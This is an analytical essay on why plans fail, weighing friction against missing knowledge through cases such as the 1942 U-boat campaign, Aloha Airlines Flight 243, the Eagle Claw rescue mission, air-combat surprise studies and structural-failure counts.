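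The usual defence of the US Navy is that it was short of ships. It had sent 50 old destroyers to Britain in 1940 and was also fighting Japan, so a planner who knew everything the British knew would still have lacked escorts in January. But according to an account from NDU Press (2023), the US National Defense University's publisher, military leaders blamed material shortages for faults in their operations and organisation. It attributes the recovery mainly to America's mobilisation and its willingness to adopt proven convoy methods. Ships and knowledge both mattered, but it is hard to say how much each contributed.

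The coastal blackout is better evidence for the knowledge view because it required no destroyers. Lights on shore made passing ships easier to see at night, but the authorities did not order the blackout until April or May. Even here, some of the people responsible may have known about the danger and judged a blackout too inconvenient.

Five famous defeats can't show what share of all plans fail for want of knowledge. Cohen and Gooch looked for failures that needed explaining, so they would have had little reason to include a fleet scattered by an unforeseeable storm.

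### Warnings that nobody puts together

The British sociologist Barry Turner found something similar in peacetime disasters. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, John Downer (2010) reports that Turner investigated a series of them in the 1970s and found that unheeded warnings had preceded every one, and that acting on the warnings would have averted the disasters. Turner held that a disaster incubates as events at odds with what people believe accumulate, but the people who notice these events often see only one part of the problem. He therefore called disasters "failures of foresight", while accepting that acting on the warnings is often very hard.

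*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), by the economist Friedrich Hayek, gives one reason for the difficulty. Much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as which ship has room for more cargo this week. It is scattered among many people and may go out of date before a central office can collect it. Hayek's remedy was to leave more decisions to the people on the spot. Watts borrows Hayek's later idea that theories of very complex matters can yield only "pattern predictions", which describe the general features of an outcome but not its details.

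By this argument, some planners are more excusable than others. Officials in Washington could not have known what every tanker captain had seen, but the British had already gathered the scattered reports about U-boats in one room and were willing to share the results.

A planner who has all the reports may still be unable to tell which ones matter. Roberta Wohlstetter, an American analyst, made this case in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She called evidence that points to a particular danger a *signal*, and the irrelevant or misleading evidence around it *noise*. In late 1941 American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, and there were many signs of a coming attack, but much of the evidence pointed to South-East Asia. On the morning of 7 December a radar station in Hawaii detected the approaching aircraft. The officer who took the report assumed they were American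 bombers due from California.

Turner and Wohlstetter can both be right, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1 situation in 1,000 leads to disaster, and a certain warning appears in 90 percent of those situations and 9 percent of the rest. Among 100,000 situations, the warning will come before 90 of the 100 disasters and appear about 8,990 times when no disaster follows. Investigators who study only disasters will find that the warning nearly always came first, but someone who receives the warning faces only about a 1 percent chance of disaster.

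Without more evidence, a planner can't raise that 1 percent by reasoning better. But the planner can work out that the risk is ten times the usual one, and that a precaution is worth taking if it reliably prevents the disaster and costs less than a hundredth of the loss. A planner can therefore make good use of a warning even when they can't tell whether it is a false alarm.

### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

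Downer makes the more radical objection that before some accidents there may be no warning anyone could recognise. His example is an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost about 18 feet of its upper fuselage at 24,000 feet over Hawaii on 28 April 1988. One flight attendant fell to her death, but the pilots landed with everyone else alive.

Boeing had designed the aircraft to survive a torn skin. Metal straps divided the fuselage into panels ten inches square, so that a crack would turn at a strap and open a flap of skin, letting the air out safely. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. On early 737s, Boeing also relied on an adhesive to carry the load where one sheet of skin overlapped the next. On the Aloha aircraft the adhesive had failed in places, salt water had got in, and the rivets had taken over the load. Small cracks grew from neighbouring rivet holes, then suddenly joined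 into one crack too long for the straps to contain.

Boeing's tests had given no sign of this. Its engineers expected the worst tears to come from broken engine blades, so they drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section of fuselage, and the skin flapped open as planned. They also pressurised and depressurised a half-section 150,000 times, twice the design goal, and found no major cracks. The Aloha aircraft had been through only 89,680 such cycles, roughly one per flight. But it was 19 years old, had faulty bonding and flew in warm, salty air, whereas the test section was new, properly bonded and in a dry laboratory.

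Downer calls an accident *epistemic* if it happens because an engineering assumption proves false even though people had good reasons to believe it. Engineers can't test every condition, so they rely on theory to decide which ones matter. If the theory is wrong, the tests may leave out the condition that would expose the mistake. Downer expects such accidents more often in innovative designs, where engineers have less experience to draw on, and he expects them to recur until somebody finds the cause. In 1954, for instance, two Comet airliners broke up about three months apart because stress had concentrated at the corners of their square windows.

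The Aloha accident is a doubtful example, however, because the joint that failed had a long history of problems. The table is based on *Boeing 737-200*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident.

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1970 | Reports of corrosion in the joints reached Boeing, which told airlines how to seal them. The sealing only partly worked. |
| 1972 | Boeing dropped the bonded joint from new aircraft and told airlines to inspect the old ones for corrosion. |
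| 1974 | Reports came in of straps separating from the skin. Boeing added a check for fatigue cracks, though nobody had yet found any in service. |
| 1987 | After cracks had appeared at four joints, Boeing recommended inspecting all of them. The FAA made the inspection compulsory for only two. |

The joint that failed in 1988, which was not one of the two, was the left-hand counterpart of a joint where inspectors had already found cracks on other aircraft.

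Aloha's aircraft also made more flights between heavy inspections than Boeing intended, and fatigue in a fuselage depends mainly on the number of flights. The airline inspected each aircraft every 15,000 flight hours, and Boeing recommended every 20,000, but Aloha's flights were so short that 15,000 hours included about as many as Boeing expected in 30,000. Boeing evaluated the airline's maintenance and noted the poor state of its most heavily used 737s, but discussed the findings only with Aloha, and the FAA's inspector could not get them. On the day of the accident, a passenger saw a crack in the fuselage while boarding and did not mention it to the crew.

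The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* that the probable cause was the failure of Aloha's maintenance programme to detect the damage. It added in a letter of recommendations that the airline had enough information about the joints to act. The Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident* reports that one board member dissented because he thought the whole airline system had been slow to deal with ageing aircraft. Downer is wary of the official verdict because American accident reports conventionally assign blame, and he points out that Aloha faced few sanctions, if any.

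Most of this evidence fits Turner's account better than Downer's. Still, the FAA concluded that many people knew the joint's history but had not fully understood what it implied. Mistaken confidence in the straps also made the error harder to discover. Experts expected a torn skin to flap open visibly, so they left the thin fuselage skin out of a special inspection programme for older aircraft. Those inspections might have revealed the cracks.

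Downer says Aloha only illustrates his argument, which he thinks holds without it. He argues that some accidents result from false beliefs, and that even the best engineering knowledge is uncertain, so some accidents must result from beliefs that were reasonable at the time. That seems right, but it doesn't tell us how common such accidents are, and he allows that many accidents, perhaps most, come from organisational errors.

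The proportion of accidents caused by missing knowledge may depend on how well an industry already deals with its avoidable faults. After a door plug came off a Boeing 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, Downer, in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, called it anomalous for such a simple, preventable error to endanger a flight. Once an industry has removed most of its simple errors, epistemic accidents should make up a larger share of the accidents that remain.

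### What better reasoning could have supplied

A cleverer planner could have closed some of these gaps without new evidence. The Americans could have worked out in December 1941 that the U-boats were coming, and the convoy records were available to study. Aloha's managers could have compared flights with flight hours. After cracks appeared in the right-hand joint, the FAA had reason to order an inspection of the matching left-hand joint. The planner would still have needed the authority to act on these conclusions, or the ability to persuade someone who had it.

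Filling other gaps in knowledge took observation rather than thought. Only an inspection could show which of Aloha's aircraft had cracked joints. The Americans could learn much about running a tracking room by asking the British, but their air crews still had to practise finding submarines.

The sudden joining of small cracks is the most difficult case. An engineer who asked how Boeing's test section differed from an aircraft in Hawaii could have listed age, salt and bad bonding, but the list would also have included many differences that turned out not to matter. Reasoning could have ranked the differences but probably could not have settled which ones were dangerous. Boeing bought and tested an old fuselage when some 737s were approaching their design life. The fuselage performed as calculated, but its bonding was sound and it had not flown in Hawaii.

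## The case that spare capacity matters more than the cause

Boeing's straps were meant to keep a tear in the fuselage small, whatever had started it. A plan can likewise survive a fault that its planner did not foresee. Arguing over whether a plan failed from friction or from missing knowledge may therefore be a waste of effort, because enough spare capacity would have dealt with either.

### Chance, ignorance and a batch of bolts

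The distinction is also partly a matter of choice. Engineers call uncertainty *aleatory* if it comes from chance and *epistemic* if it comes from ignorance. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, classify uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, with more data or a better model, and as aleatory if not. Two competent engineers can therefore classify the same unknown differently. The test for a knowledge gap has a similar weakness, because it depends on what somebody could have found out beforehand.

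Some analysts doubt that the split is worth making. A panel of the US National Academies, reviewing a method for estimating earthquake hazard, objected that the split depended on which models analysts chose, and questioned whether analysts needed it. Researchers at PNNL, a US government laboratory, report that they sometimes encounter the view in nuclear safety that the ambiguity is unimportant if it doesn't affect any decision.

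Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen think it can matter to decisions whether uncertainty comes from chance or missing knowledge, because missing knowledge may make random events depend on one another. Suppose a walkway hangs from ten bolts from the same batch and needs only eight of them. The bolts vary a little in strength by chance, and a weak one probably has strong neighbours. But the engineer doesn't know how good the batch was, and if the steel was poor, all ten bolts are weak, including the two spares. Although the bolts don't affect each other, an engineer who treats their strengths as independent will ignore this shared uncertainty and think the walkway safer than it is.

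### Six helicopters out of eight

Operation Eagle Claw, the American attempt to rescue hostages seized at the US embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979, shows how much spare capacity can matter. On the evening of 24 April 1980, eight RH-53D helicopters left the aircraft carrier *Nimitz* to fly nearly 600 nautical miles in the dark to Desert One, a strip of Iranian desert where C-130 transport aircraft would meet them with fuel and the rescue troops. Commanders had decided in advance that they needed six working helicopters to continue from there. Only five were still working, so they called off the mission. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter hit a C-130, and eight men died.

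The main public inquiry is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980), written by six officers under Admiral James Holloway who had played no part in the operation.

If each of n helicopters gets through in working order with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least k of them do is

P = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i helicopters out of n. Take p as 75 percent. Of eight helicopters, exactly six get through 31 percent of the time, exactly seven 27 percent and all eight 10 percent, so at least six do so about 68 percent of the time. With ten helicopters the figure is about 92 percent.

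The 75 percent is best treated as an illustration. It comes from Sam Savage, who writes about the misuse of averages and claims that the planners sent eight helicopters because 75 percent of eight is six. His point about averages is sound, since a force that is large enough on average can still be too small one time in three. But Holloway's group gave no reliability percentage in its public report and described a different process. The number of helicopters rose in steps from four to eight as the rescue force grew and warmer weather reduced what each one could lift. The planners relied on the judgement of experienced pilots, and a risk analysis of 18 months of records for the whole RH-53D fleet seemed to support that judgement.

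The answer depends heavily on that figure. If each helicopter were 90 percent reliable, eight would be enough 96 percent of the time, and the planners' choice would look sensible. But according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Desert One*, Charles Beckwith, who led the ground force, and other Vietnam veterans doubted the helicopters' reliability beforehand.

Holloway's group thought that a planner free of other constraints would probably have asked for at least ten helicopters under the task force's combat rules, eleven in the most likely case and up to twelve based on peacetime records. At 75 percent reliability, the chances of success would be 92, 97 and 99 percent. Those numbers of helicopters would therefore suit a planner who assumed about 75 percent reliability and wanted to be fairly sure of success, though other combinations of reliability and desired certainty would fit too. The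 actual outcome is weak evidence of the true reliability because it happened only once. Having five or fewer working helicopters out of eight is an ordinary result at 75 percent reliability and a rare one, about 1 in 26, at 90 percent.

A planner who is unsure of p has the same problem as the engineer with the bolts. Suppose every helicopter in the fleet has the same reliability, which is equally likely to be 90 percent or 60 percent. The average is still 75 percent, but the spares help less. The table uses invented inputs to compare this case with one in which everybody knows the reliability but there is also a 10 percent chance that some event stops every helicopter at once.

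| Helicopters sent | 75% each, independent | 90% or 60% for all, nobody knows which | 75% each, plus a 10% chance that all stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 68% | 64% | 61% |
| 10 | 92% | 82% | 83% |
| 12 | 99% | 92% | 89% |

With eight helicopters, not knowing their reliability lowers the chance of success by only four percentage points. With twelve, it makes failure more than five times as likely. A planner can make up for not knowing the reliability by sending more helicopters, because even unreliable ones sometimes get through, but no number of helicopters will raise the chance of success in the last column above 90 percent.

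In practice, planners nearly always face some of this ignorance. According to *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, engineers who calculate the chance that a structure will fail usually assume they know the exact probability distributions, but knowing them is almost impossible in real applications.

### What stopped the three helicopters

About two hours into the flight, the crew of helicopter number 6 saw a warning light for a rotor blade. An RH-53D's blades contain pressurized nitrogen, and a loss of pressure may mean a cracked blade or only a leaking valve or seal. The crew landed, confirmed the loss of pressure on a gauge at the blade, and abandoned the helicopter, as normal procedure required. Another helicopter picked them up.

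The Department of Defense's *DOD Testimony in Rescue Operation* (1980), from two weeks after the mission, says that flying on would have been unacceptably dangerous. Holloway's group was less sure. Related models had suffered 31 cracks in the part concerned, three of which led to crashes. But nobody had found a crack in an RH-53D in more than 38,000 flying hours, and workshops had examined 43 of its blades after similar warnings and found them all sound. Even with that record, perhaps one warning in 15 could still indicate a real crack. The manufacturer had calculated in 1974 that a blade would last about 27 hours at 120 knots after a crack began. The US Air Force let its own helicopters of this family fly for five hours after a warning if they kept to 130 knots or less. Number 6 was probably about three hours from Desert One.

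The loss of pressure was a breakdown, which is a form of friction. The decision to abandon the helicopter also involved missing knowledge. The crew could not have worked out the blades' record in the air, but somebody could have looked it up months earlier, and crews had already encountered the same warning in training. Holloway's group claimed only that the crew could have made a better-informed decision, not that they should have flown on.

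Helicopter number 2 is a simpler case. It was also about two hours out when a nut cracked, hydraulic fluid drained away, and the pump burned out. The crew flew on to Desert One with one hydraulic system left, but nobody could repair the other before daylight. This was friction, and no one has pointed to any knowledge that would have prevented it.

Number 5 had the most complicated failure. It was deep in a cloud of dust when the fan that cooled a power supply stopped because its motor failed. The power supply overheated and failed, and the pilots lost their heading reference. Other flight instruments ran on the same supply and failed or became intermittent, so having several of them gave little protection. The crew went down to about 75 feet and still couldn't see the ground. Mountains lay less than half an hour ahead. After four hours in the air, they turned back and reached the *Nimitz*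 with only minutes of fuel left.

They had been about 25 minutes from clear air and 55 minutes from Desert One. The pilot said afterwards that he would probably have continued had he known that the weather there was clear. The crew of the leading C-130 knew, but under the mission's strict radio rules nobody told him. A breakdown and bad weather created the danger, but he turned back partly because he lacked information that one message could have given him. It is unclear whether he would have made it through the last of the dust without reliable instruments.

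Investigators also considered whether the failures had a common cause. On the morning of the mission, a fire-protection system on the carrier accidentally sprayed five of the eight helicopters with salt water and foam. Crews rinsed and tested them, and the Department of Defense concluded that the soaking had caused none of the failures.

When the inquiry came out, The Press ran the headline *'Bad luck' foiled rescue attempt* (1980). Luck played a large part, but so did unused knowledge. This mixture supports the spare-capacity view, because one more working helicopter would have given the mission the six it needed, whatever caused each of the three losses.

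### Dust

The view is less convincing for the dust, which the helicopters met about three hours after take-off. The crews could no longer see each other in what one account compares to "a bowl of dark milk", and some pilots suffered severe vertigo. The leader turned back and landed, followed by number 2. He expected the rest to do the same, but they had flown on, and he waited about 20 minutes before setting off again.

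Dust delayed every helicopter that got through, though numbers 6 and 2 had failed before they reached it. The first helicopter to reach Desert One was about 50 minutes late, and the last two, including number 2, were about 85 minutes late. The planners had allowed an hour of darkness for contingencies. To leave with six helicopters, the commander would have had to wait for the last. Holloway's group warned that even if all six had been fit, the late start could have endangered the next stage and led to something worse than an abandoned mission. Extra helicopters might have let the force leave without the slowest ones, but they could not have made up the first 50 minutes of delay.

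The Department of Defense maintained that nobody could have forecast the dust on that particular night. That may well be true, but the frequency of dust was known. The plan's weather annex contained a table of it by place and month, based on a 1970 intelligence survey that the task force had obtained by December 1979. The helicopter pilots said that nobody had told them about it. For secrecy, the forecasters had little or no direct contact with the pilots, and an intelligence officer carried the weather information between them. The timing of the dust was therefore friction, but it surprised the pilots because they lacked knowledge that a conversation could have given them.

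A C-130 flying ahead of the helicopters would have found the dust in time, but the planners had decided against sending one because another aircraft on the route might attract attention. Under Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition, the dust was a matter of chance for a planner with only forecasts, but of ignorance for one prepared to send an aircraft to look.

Holloway's group also proposed letting C-130s lead the helicopters to Desert One. The C-130s carried navigators and better equipment for flying low at night, and they could fly slowly enough. The group thought this would most likely have brought number 5 through. It would have been a different kind of spare capacity, a second way of finding the route that did not require the helicopter pilots to see the ground. But a planner would have had to think about causes to choose it, because adding more helicopters of the same kind helps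 with cracked nuts but does little about dust.

### Secrecy and rehearsal

Many of the mission's weaknesses came from its secrecy, which the investigators found hard to judge. They agreed that the rescue depended completely on surprise, because the captors might otherwise have killed or moved the hostages. The secrecy had worked, and they were reluctant to call it excessive. But it had led the planners to review their own work instead of asking outsiders, and to tell most people only their own part. As far as the investigators could discover, nobody had issued a final written plan before the mission. They thought a more precise plan for keeping the secret would have allowed most of their suggested changes without giving anything away.

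The group contradicted itself on extra helicopters. It warned in its detailed analysis that more aircraft would increase the risk of discovery, but stated in its conclusions that the *Nimitz* could have carried more without any loss of secrecy. The second statement is easier to make in hindsight, because nobody discovered the eight helicopters.

Official accounts also disagree about rehearsals. The Department of Defense said that all parts of the force took part in four full-scale rehearsals. Holloway's group found that the whole force had never rehearsed the final plan together. The group's version seems more likely, at least for Desert One, because the task force's commander did not settle on the site until 7 April. A week later, crews practised the refuelling with two C-130s and four helicopters. On the night of the mission, there were more aircraft and the noise of 28 engines, and some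 helicopter pilots did not know who was giving them orders.

The fatal collision happened there, after the decision to withdraw. One helicopter needed more fuel for the flight back to the carrier, so another had to move out of its way. The second helicopter lifted off in a cloud of its own dust, drifted right and struck the C-130 with its rotor. This looks like an execution error in very bad conditions, though the official account describes the movement without explaining it. Holloway's group thought that a full rehearsal would probably have exposed the command problems, but did not claim that it would have prevented the crash.

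### Adapting instead of adding

Rehearsal prepares people for trouble whose exact form nobody knows. Clausewitz thought that only an army's familiarity with war could reduce friction in war. He compared an experienced soldier to someone whose eyes have adjusted to a dark room, where a newcomer sees nothing. He considered peacetime exercises a weak substitute, but far more useful if they included some friction, so that officers had to use their judgement. He thought soldiers would be partly familiar with a difficulty if they had met it even once.

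The choice of helicopter pilots partly supports him. The task force began with a minesweeping squadron, because it flew the right helicopter, and added Marine pilots who knew assault missions. Progress was poor, and in December the task force replaced nine pilots. Holloway's group judged that pilots can learn a similar helicopter more easily than a new kind of mission. The Air Force had 96 pilots with current practice in long-range flying and aerial refuelling on related models. But the group found nothing to suggest that any other crews would have done better on the night of 24 April. Training had included some flying in fog and other poor visibility, but it had not prepared anyone for about two hours in dust.

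Moltke's doubts about plans led him to conclude that commanders should decide less in advance. *Book Recommendation*, an online summary of a modern book about his methods, quotes him advising them not to order more than necessary or "plan beyond the circumstances you can foresee". The Prussian army normally told subordinates what it wanted to achieve and why, and left much of the method to them.

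In *The Art of Action*, Stephen Bungay, a British military historian and management writer, divides friction into three gaps, according to an RAF review. The knowledge gap is between what leaders would like to know and what they do know. The alignment gap is between what they want people to do and what people do, and the effects gap is between what they expect their actions to achieve and what happens. Bungay's knowledge gap is wider than the one defined earlier because it includes things that nobody could have found out. Leaders usually respond to these gaps by asking for more detailed information and issuing more detailed instructions, according to *Closing Implementation Gaps* in strategy+business. Bungay thinks they should make their intentions clear and let people adjust.

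Eagle Claw had all three gaps. The pilots knew nothing of the dust, the leader landed while the others flew on, and the radio silence meant to protect the mission helped to end it. More detailed orders would not have helped a crew much if they could not see the ground. Letting people adjust also has a limit, because they need to know what is happening. The pilot of number 5 understood the purpose of the mission and made a reasonable decision given what he knew, but he did not know that number 2 was failing or that the mission would stop if he turned back. He would not have learned this from a clearer statement of intent. The leader's decision to land was also reasonable, but it scattered the force further.

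### What spare capacity costs

Extra parts bring extra faults, as Perrow warned about safety devices, and the blade warning on number 6 is a good example. The device was there because a cracked blade can kill a crew, and such cracks had caused crashes on related helicopters. On the RH-53D it had given dozens of warnings without revealing a crack, and because of a warning on 24 April, the mission lost a helicopter that may have been fit to fly. The device can still be useful in ordinary flying, where a needless landing does little harm, but in Iran the landing used up one of the force's two spare helicopters.

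Extra units also increase the risk of discovery. Suppose that each helicopter beyond the first eight has an independent 5 percent chance of revealing the mission, and that each helicopter is 75 percent reliable. The chance of getting six to Desert One undetected rises from 68 percent with eight to 79 percent with nine and 83 percent with ten, stays about the same with eleven, and falls to 80 percent with twelve. The 5 percent is made up, but if each added aircraft brings even the same small risk of discovery, adding more will eventually do harm. Holloway's group thought ten or eleven would have been reasonable, but accepted that the extra risk of discovery had to be weighed against the gain.

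Adding one kind of spare capacity can also reduce another. Desert One had enough fuel for at least ten helicopters, but only if the force cut into its reserve. Even with the smaller force used that night, one helicopter needed more fuel for the flight home and could not get it from its own C-130 without endangering that aircraft's return, which is why the others were changing position before the collision. A larger force would have had more spare helicopters at the refuelling site, but less fuel for each and less room to move.

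The worst problem is that somebody has to decide how much spare capacity to provide, and that requires a model of what might go wrong. Boeing's engineers sized their straps using a model that left out small cracks joining up. A planner who doesn't have to predict the particular fault still has to know roughly how large the faults will be, how often they will occur and whether they will occur together, and may not know any of these things.

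A plan's needs may also change. The planners of Eagle Claw first thought six helicopters were enough for the whole mission, with a reserve for breakdowns. They then added troops and equipment, and the weather grew warmer. Holloway's group concluded that eight helicopters would have given adequate cover for the original assault force. By April the force had grown so much that it needed at least six, and most of the former reserve was carrying people.

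## What counts of causes show in air combat, buildings and hospitals

To count the causes of failure, researchers have collected many cases from fighter combat, buildings and bridges, and medical diagnosis, and sorted each collection by a single set of rules. Their percentages mostly don't settle the argument over whether plans fail from friction or from missing knowledge, because the results depend heavily on what each group decided to call a cause.

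### Pilots who never saw the attacker

Air combat suits this kind of counting because a fight involves few aircraft and often has a clear loser. Pilots made estimates long before anyone counted. Mark Hubbard, who flew American escort fighters over Europe in the Second World War, thought that nine in ten downed fighter pilots never saw who hit them. Erich Hartmann, a German pilot with 352 kills, the most of any pilot in history, said that 80 percent of his victims never saw him.

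The US Air Force reconstructed the air fights of the Vietnam War in a series of studies called Project Red Baron. Watts relies on its count for December 1971 to January 1973, which covers 112 aircraft, 75 of them North Vietnamese and 37 American. Analysts found that 67 crews (60 percent) apparently had not known about the attack, and another 24 (21 percent) noticed too late to defend themselves. Together, these two groups made up 81 percent of the crews. The other 21 crews apparently knew in time to respond but still lost.

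Other counts are close to this. In 1975, instructors at the US Navy's fighter school taught that 55 to 60 percent of the American crews lost in South-East Asia had not seen the attacker until after the hit, and that another 25 percent had seen it too late. Israeli F-16 pilots reported that 60 percent of the pilots they shot down with missiles in 1982 did not react before the missile arrived. The agreement is reassuring, but the American figures describe the same war as the earlier count, and a pilot who didn't react may have seen the missile and frozen.

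Two-thirds of the crews in the Red Baron count were North Vietnamese. The American analysts presumably couldn't interview them and had to infer what they knew from how they flew. The count also includes only fights in which somebody lost an aircraft. Crews must sometimes have survived attacks they didn't notice, and without knowing how often, nobody can say how much being unaware increased the danger.

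### Is an unseen attacker friction?

Watts counts these losses as evidence of friction, using the idea of *situation awareness*, a crew's grasp of where everyone in the fight is, what they are doing and where they will be a few seconds later. Since general friction includes uncertain information, a crew with a worse picture than its opponent faces more friction, and he concludes that a lack of awareness was the root cause of about four losses in five. He distinguishes awareness from friction, though. The 24 crews who noticed too late understood their situation in the last few seconds but had no good options left.

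Under the narrower definitions, a loss to an unseen enemy behind the aircraft can count as either friction or a knowledge gap, depending partly on when the plan was made. If the plan is the one the squadron wrote before take-off, the loss is friction, because nobody could have known where a particular enemy fighter would be an hour later. If the plan is the turn the pilot was making at the time, a wingman or radar controller may already have seen the enemy, and the loss comes from a knowledge gap that one radio call could have closed. If the pilot knew he should keep checking behind him but was too busy to do it, he made an execution error, which is also friction. An analyst could therefore move all 91 crews from one class to the other without disputing any fact about what happened.

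Peacetime trials help a little, because testers can change one thing at a time. In the late 1970s, American F-14s and F-15s fought smaller F-5Es, standing in for the Soviet MiG-21, over an instrumented range in Nevada. In one of these trials, ACEVAL, which included 360 valid engagements, the testers varied the number of aircraft on each side and how much help each side initially got from ground controllers. S. R. Dvorchak, an Air Force officer who analysed the data, concluded that interactions between the people involved had mattered five times as much as the things the testers had varied. The designers had assumed that the quality of the equipment would mostly decide who won once fighters could fire radar-guided missiles from beyond visual range.

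The rules of the trial favoured that result, since a crew had to identify its target by eye before firing, which wasted much of the advantage of a long-range missile. A later trial met this objection. From 1981, crews from ordinary squadrons flew more than 1,200 engagements in simulators to test a new radar-guided missile, the AMRAAM, and in half of the standard trials they could fire beyond visual range. Situation awareness still turned out to be "the single most important factor affecting engagement outcomes." (Equipment did matter: the side with the better aircraft and missiles shot down more aircraft for each one it lost.)

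Pilots had particular trouble with *sorting*, or deciding who attacks whom. Analysts reviewed about 140 four-against-four ACEVAL fights, including practice flights, and found none in which the pilots had sorted their targets perfectly. In the most famous fight, one side left two opponents untargeted at the start and quickly lost two aircraft to them. All eight aircraft "died" within 1 minute and 52 seconds.

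### What the data link changed

From September 1993 to September 1994, an American squadron tried out 20 F-15Cs with a data link called JTIDS. The link showed each pilot the friendly and hostile aircraft that others on the network had found, and the targets that other pilots in his flight had chosen. The opponents were F-15s supported by radar aircraft, roughly the combination that had shot down 28 Iraqi fighters without loss in 1991. In mock combat, the F-15s with the link shot down at least four aircraft for each one they lost. If the two sides would otherwise have been even, the link cut its users' share of the losses from half to a fifth or less.

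This suggests that others on a surprised crew's side know much of what the crew doesn't. That is a reason to code unawareness as missing knowledge, of the scattered kind that Hayek described. But the link also showed pilots which targets the others had chosen, so some of the gain came from better coordination. The evidence is also thin, because Watts took the ratio from a trade magazine, a briefing by the squadron that flew the trial, and conversations.

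He expects the advantage to disappear once both sides have such a link, because the outcome will again depend on which pilots make better use of what they see. He is probably right that the ratio will become even. But an even ratio would also result if both sides had almost stopped taking each other by surprise, so it cannot show whether friction has fallen or has only become equal for the two sides.

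### Eight hundred failed structures

Duckenfield (2016), in *A Review of Structural Failures in Ireland*, describes a list of 42 collapsed iron bridges that the Swiss engineer Edouard Elskes published in 1894. Elskes attributed only four of the collapses to unusual effects such as impacts. He listed ten under construction or dismantling and nine under load tests, categories that show when the bridges fell but not why. For eleven, he could say only that the bridge had been too weak.

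The best-known modern count is Matousek and Schneider's 1976 study, *Untersuchungen zur Struktur des Sicherheitsproblems von Bauwerken*, from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich. It covers 800 failures, using information from insurance companies, according to *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases* (Terwel, Boot and Nelisse). Matousek and Schneider concluded that effective checking could have prevented many of these failures. *What Goes up, Shouldn't Come down* (Love, Lopez and colleagues, 2011) cites the study for the finding that gross errors can cause 80 to 90 percent of failures in buildings, bridges and similar structures.

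There is also a more detailed breakdown, but its source is weak. *On Ethics and Engineering Disasters* (cheme_wordsmithy, 2012), a post on an engineers' blog, takes it from a Stony Brook University page and doesn't say who did the study. The study is very likely a Swiss one of 800 structural failures. The figures cover only failures in which engineers were at fault. The right-hand column, which is not in the blog post, sorts the figures by the three classes.

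| Reported fault | Share | Likely class |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient knowledge | 36% | Knowledge gap |
| Underestimating an influence | 16% | Mostly a gap closable by reasoning |
| Ignorance, carelessness or negligence | 14% | Mixed |
| Forgetfulness or error | 13% | Execution error, so friction |
| Relying on others without enough checking | 9% | Mixed |
| Objectively unknown situation | 7% | Friction, if nobody could have found out |
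| Unclear responsibilities, poor quality, other | 5% | Unclear |

On this sorting, about half of the engineers' faults are knowledge gaps, a fifth are fairly clearly friction, and the rest could be either. The table presumably leaves out failures caused by a builder's slip or a freak storm, because no engineer was at fault, so friction could well account for a larger share of all failures.

The labels also overlap. For example, the Hotel New World in Singapore collapsed in 1986, killing 33 people. Love and colleagues report that the structural engineer had left the building's own weight out of his calculations. He surely knew that a building has to support its own weight, but a coder could still defend labelling the error as forgetfulness, carelessness or insufficient knowledge of how to do the calculation. The inquiry also found poor construction, extra loads added later, and a lack of maintenance.

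Checking can catch such mistakes without settling what kind they are. Love and colleagues cite a later estimate by Schneider that rigorous design checks can detect 32 percent of errors, and that an independent third party could raise this to as much as 55 percent, which still leaves nearly half undetected. A colleague could presumably spot many of the detectable errors in the design, without a new test or site visit.

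### Three Dutch lists

The Dutch study by Terwel and colleagues compares three sets of failures from one country: 401 cases from a building-industry newspaper, 189 from a confidential reporting scheme and 151 from arbitration awards, which settle disputes about who should pay.

| Type of error | Newspaper | Confidential reports | Arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 16% | 65% | 34% |
| Construction | 43% | 35% | 33% |
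| Both | 16% | – | 23% |
| Use | 8% | – | 3% |
| Force majeure, materials and other | 17% | – | 7% |
| Cases with unknown type of error | 128 | none listed | 15 |

Someone who read only the newspaper would blame builders, while someone who read only the confidential reports would blame designers. The sources differ because journalists rarely hear about a calculation that somebody corrected in time. Building inspectors and structural engineers sent in over 80 percent of the confidential reports, and in 84 percent of those cases they had caught the mistake before it did any damage.

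Terwel and colleagues conclude that human error causes about 90 percent of failures. They quote a very broad definition of error from the psychologist James Reason, which covers all occasions on which a planned sequence of activities "fails to achieve its intended outcome". Nearly every failed plan fits that definition, so an error in this sense does not necessarily involve missing knowledge or carelessness. The rest of Reason's sentence excludes failures due to chance. In practice, Terwel and colleagues also asked whether a competent practitioner would have done better and, if not, set the case aside as force majeure.

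Force majeure covers both friction and missing knowledge. It includes loads from snow, rain or traffic that were higher than anyone could reasonably have expected, which is friction. It also includes the use of stainless steel in swimming pools before people in the industry commonly knew it was unsuitable. That is closer to what Downer calls an epistemic accident, but if a few specialists did know, it was a knowledge gap that somebody could have closed by asking them.

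The newspaper percentages are also uncertain because they seem to exclude the 128 cases in which the type of error is unknown. Force majeure's share of all 401 cases falls to about 12 percent if none of those 128 was force majeure, and rises to about 43 percent if all of them were.

### Doctors who had the facts

Research on medical diagnosis separates what people knew from how they interpreted it, a distinction the engineering studies tend to blur. The standard study is *Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine* (2005) by Mark Graber, Nancy Franklin and Ruthanna Gordon. They collected 100 errors from autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, hospitals' own quality reviews and voluntary reports, then read the records and interviewed the doctors where they could. Ninety of the errors had injured a patient, and 33 patients had died.

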